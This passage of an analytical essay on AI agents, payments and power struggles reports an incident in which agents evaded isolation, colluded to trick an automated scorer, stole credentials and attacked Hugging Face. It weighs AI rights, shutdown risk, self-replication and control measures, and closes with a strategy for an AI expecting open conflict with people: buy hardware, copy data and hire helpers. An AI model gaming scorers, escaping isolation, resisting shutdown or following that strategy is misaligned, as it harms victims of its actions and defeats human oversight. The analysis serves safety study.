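In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the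 agents joined the attack.

METR's account of the agents' collaboration mentions no payment of money. It describes a few cases of barter, such as one agent offering to run a background program for another in exchange for the same service. These trades were a very small minority of the activity. The agents stole outside resources instead of paying for them, using login details they had found exposed online and a computing environment that another company's customer had rented.

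The agents had unusually similar aims. About 95% ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared the goal of finding a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. A trick that worked for one might work for all, and sharing it took little effort. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

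Some agents even risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, and pressured agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. In the formula above, c was close to zero for these agents, so even a small w was enough. A market would have led to similar volunteers, because the agents with the least to lose would have accepted the lowest price.

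Altruism was probably not the main motive for joining the attack. METR examined 100 agents that joined around the busiest time and found that 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 showed interest in helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. The investigators relied on AI agents for this classification and didn't check it in detail. They did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

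Shared aims didn't prevent every dispute. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes posted under the wrong name. In response, they made informal rules about who owned a job and who could veto it, and at least 19 agents began publishing keys for signing their messages. These rules worked in many cases but not all.

Money would have been of little use to most of these agents, because their goal was a passing score and their runs would end soon after they got one. Money would become useful if a group needed help from agents with other goals, or a resource it couldn't make or steal. The incident is strong evidence that AIs can organise a large attack without paying each other, but it is weaker evidence about rival systems because nearly all the agents were copies of one model.

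METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 of AI computing credits in six days of work. That is 63% of the value of all the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues found on Base in a month.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs money would make conflict less dangerous. They think human-level AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under current law, such an AI would be a company's property. If its goals only partly matched the company's, the company would have good reason to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI would have good reason to resist, so each side would do best by striking first.

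Invented payoffs show how trade could change this. Each cell gives one side's payoff from its choice.

| One side's choice | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 4 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 6 | 2 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, it depends on the probability p that the other side keeps the peace. Peace pays better if

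10p > 6p + 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

The extra gains come from many ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein don't think the two sides could rely on a signed promise never to attack, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could take that right back as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

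The strongest reply is that an AI's earnings could make it better at fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's own example, people pay the AI with computing power. If this raised the payoff from a surprise attack from 6 to 12, attacking would again be better for every value of p. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this danger. They oppose rights for AIs to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and they warn that an AI able to coordinate with many copies might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. But an AI that can buy unlimited computing power already has much of what it needs to make copies. Their proposal would be safer with limits on how much computing power an AI may buy.

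The argument also fails if people run out of things to offer. Salib and Goldstein think this could take a long time because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by paying them to maintain its servers, if its own time is better spent on other work.

The model is about people and AIs, but rival AIs could have the same reason to trade with each other. An AI that buys from its rival has more to lose from a fight than one that doesn't, because it would lose a good supplier if it destroyed the rival.

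### Keeping agents' money apart

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, worry more about accidents that spread than about a planned takeover. They expect a "sandbox economy", made up of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other, to emerge by default and to be highly permeable, meaning that events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. Automated trading probably caused the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and a crash among agents could spread in a similar way.

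A separate currency for AI agents could partly insulate household savings from the markets where agents trade. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and receives agent currency, which it can use later for a request that matters more to its user. If neither assistant could freely change the currency into dollars, a sudden price swing would have less effect on household savings. In a power struggle, the same restriction would limit how quickly a system that had grown rich by trading with other agents could turn its wealth into dollars. If the limit were $1,000 a day, the system could convert at most $30,000 in 30 days, whatever its balance.

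The barrier can't be complete, because agents have to buy things from people and ordinary businesses. Tomašev and colleagues say a fully sealed economy would be useless. A system could also avoid the exchange limit by paying another agent inside the sandbox to do something outside it. Agents already use USDC, which sellers and exchanges accept, so few developers would choose a restricted currency unless others did too. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is.

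A separate currency also doesn't prevent cooperation that doesn't use money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through shared software even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. METR believes that together they achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. A safety test of one agent can therefore miss what a thousand could do together. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related difficulty in agent markets, where no one party may be able to see what the whole system is doing. Limits on payment need to be combined with monitoring of messages and shared computers.

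### Registration, records and assets that a court can seize

Hadfield and Koh start from the institutions that human markets rely on, such as legal identity, company registers and courts. They consider two ways to make agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or organisation that answers for everything it does, but the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. The other is to let an agent sue and be sued in its own name, which would require it to have assets that a court could seize.

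Hadfield and Koh consider records of past behaviour, licences for sensitive work and platforms where agents would have to trade under supervision. Records could work badly if agents can alter them. In a model by Harry Pei that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders who can manipulate their records, but sometimes survives among traders with shorter lives.

Registration could help even if a system planning to seize power doesn't register, provided the sellers of important resources require it. An unregistered agent might still be able to buy a five-cent translation, but it would have a harder time renting 10,000 chips if every large data centre had to check the register. The rule would be weakest where many small owners hold the chips, or in a country that doesn't enforce it.

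An agent whose assets can be seized can still have the fourth ability, keeping a balance against its deployer's wishes, unless the deployer is the one who can seize them. Salib and Goldstein's peace argument depends on an AI trusting that its developer won't take its earnings at will, while Hadfield and Koh's second option works only if a court can take them after the AI causes harm. A custodian that obeyed courts but not the developer could satisfy both conditions. It would also give people a way to stop a payment, so the fourth premise would fail for as long as the custodian and the courts remained independent of the AI.

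### Wealth and human control

According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), some experts fear that rights for AIs would make them harder to control by outlawing the off-switch that people would need if an AI became dangerous. The paper argues that legal systems routinely resolve conflicts between human rights, and that the same principles could apply to AIs.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is weaker if people use the switch freely. Suppose an AI gains $1,000 a month from trade and faces a probability h of shutdown each month. Its expected total gains are 1,000/h dollars, which is $10,000 at a 10% risk and $100,000 at 1%. Frequent, arbitrary shutdowns therefore give an AI less reason to keep the peace. Requiring a hearing to establish good grounds for a shutdown could lower h without removing the switch, but in an emergency people would have to switch the AI off first and hold the hearing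 afterwards.

Hadfield and Koh summarise a more troubling argument that doesn't depend on legal rights or hostile intentions. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from the rest. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants spread until machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

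A small difference in growth rate matters because it compounds. If mutants start as 1% of all machines and grow by 10% per generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves, mutants are in the majority after 49 generations. An agent that spends all its income on more computing has a similar advantage over one that hands its income to an owner, and it could gain a larger share of the economy without planning to.

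The best answer is that such growth requires chips and electricity, which people can refuse to sell. Agents that multiply without earning anything for people should also become easier to notice as they use more electricity. But people would have to be willing to turn away a customer that pays well. A government could tax AIs' income and share the proceeds, though Salib and Goldstein warn that extreme taxes would destroy the benefits of letting AIs trade.

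### Money in open conflict

R and S bid against each other in a working economy, where the issuer honoured its tokens and C could spend what it earned. In an open conflict, each side might try to seize the issuer, the courts or the data centres, and money would lose value as others came to doubt that it would still buy anything.

A payment for computing needs at least four things to work: the issuer must honour the token, the ledger must process the transfer, the seller must keep its promise, and the data centre must keep running. If each has an 80% chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that all four work is

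0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The buyer bears all four risks, but only the first two affect whether the seller gets money it can use. The seller's chance of that is 0.8² = 64%, so it would want to be paid about 56% more, or in something it could use at once. The risks would probably be connected in practice, since an attack on a data centre could also stop a ledger that runs on its machines. The seller might refuse USDC if it expected the coin to become worthless the next day.

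How much payment systems would matter in a power struggle depends on how much of the ordinary economy survives. Salib and Goldstein discuss the "realist" view that law has little effect on conflicts between states because no higher authority can enforce it. They reply that AI companies, police and other officials are subject to domestic law, which could still restrain some military deployments even in a severe conflict between humans and AIs. If law limited the conflict in this way, banks and issuers might stay open, and the side with access to them would have much the same advantage as S had when the issuer froze R. A rival that gained control of the issuer's systems could freeze everyone else's tokens, including those of the people who were meant to have the power to freeze them.

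A system that expected open conflict would do better to spend its money early, while sellers still trusted the currency. It could buy hardware, copy useful data and hire helpers. Prepaid computing would be less reliable than hardware, because it depends on the data centre's owner keeping a promise. A helper that worked only for money would have little reason to stay once the money bought nothing, though one that shared the system's aims might carry on without pay.
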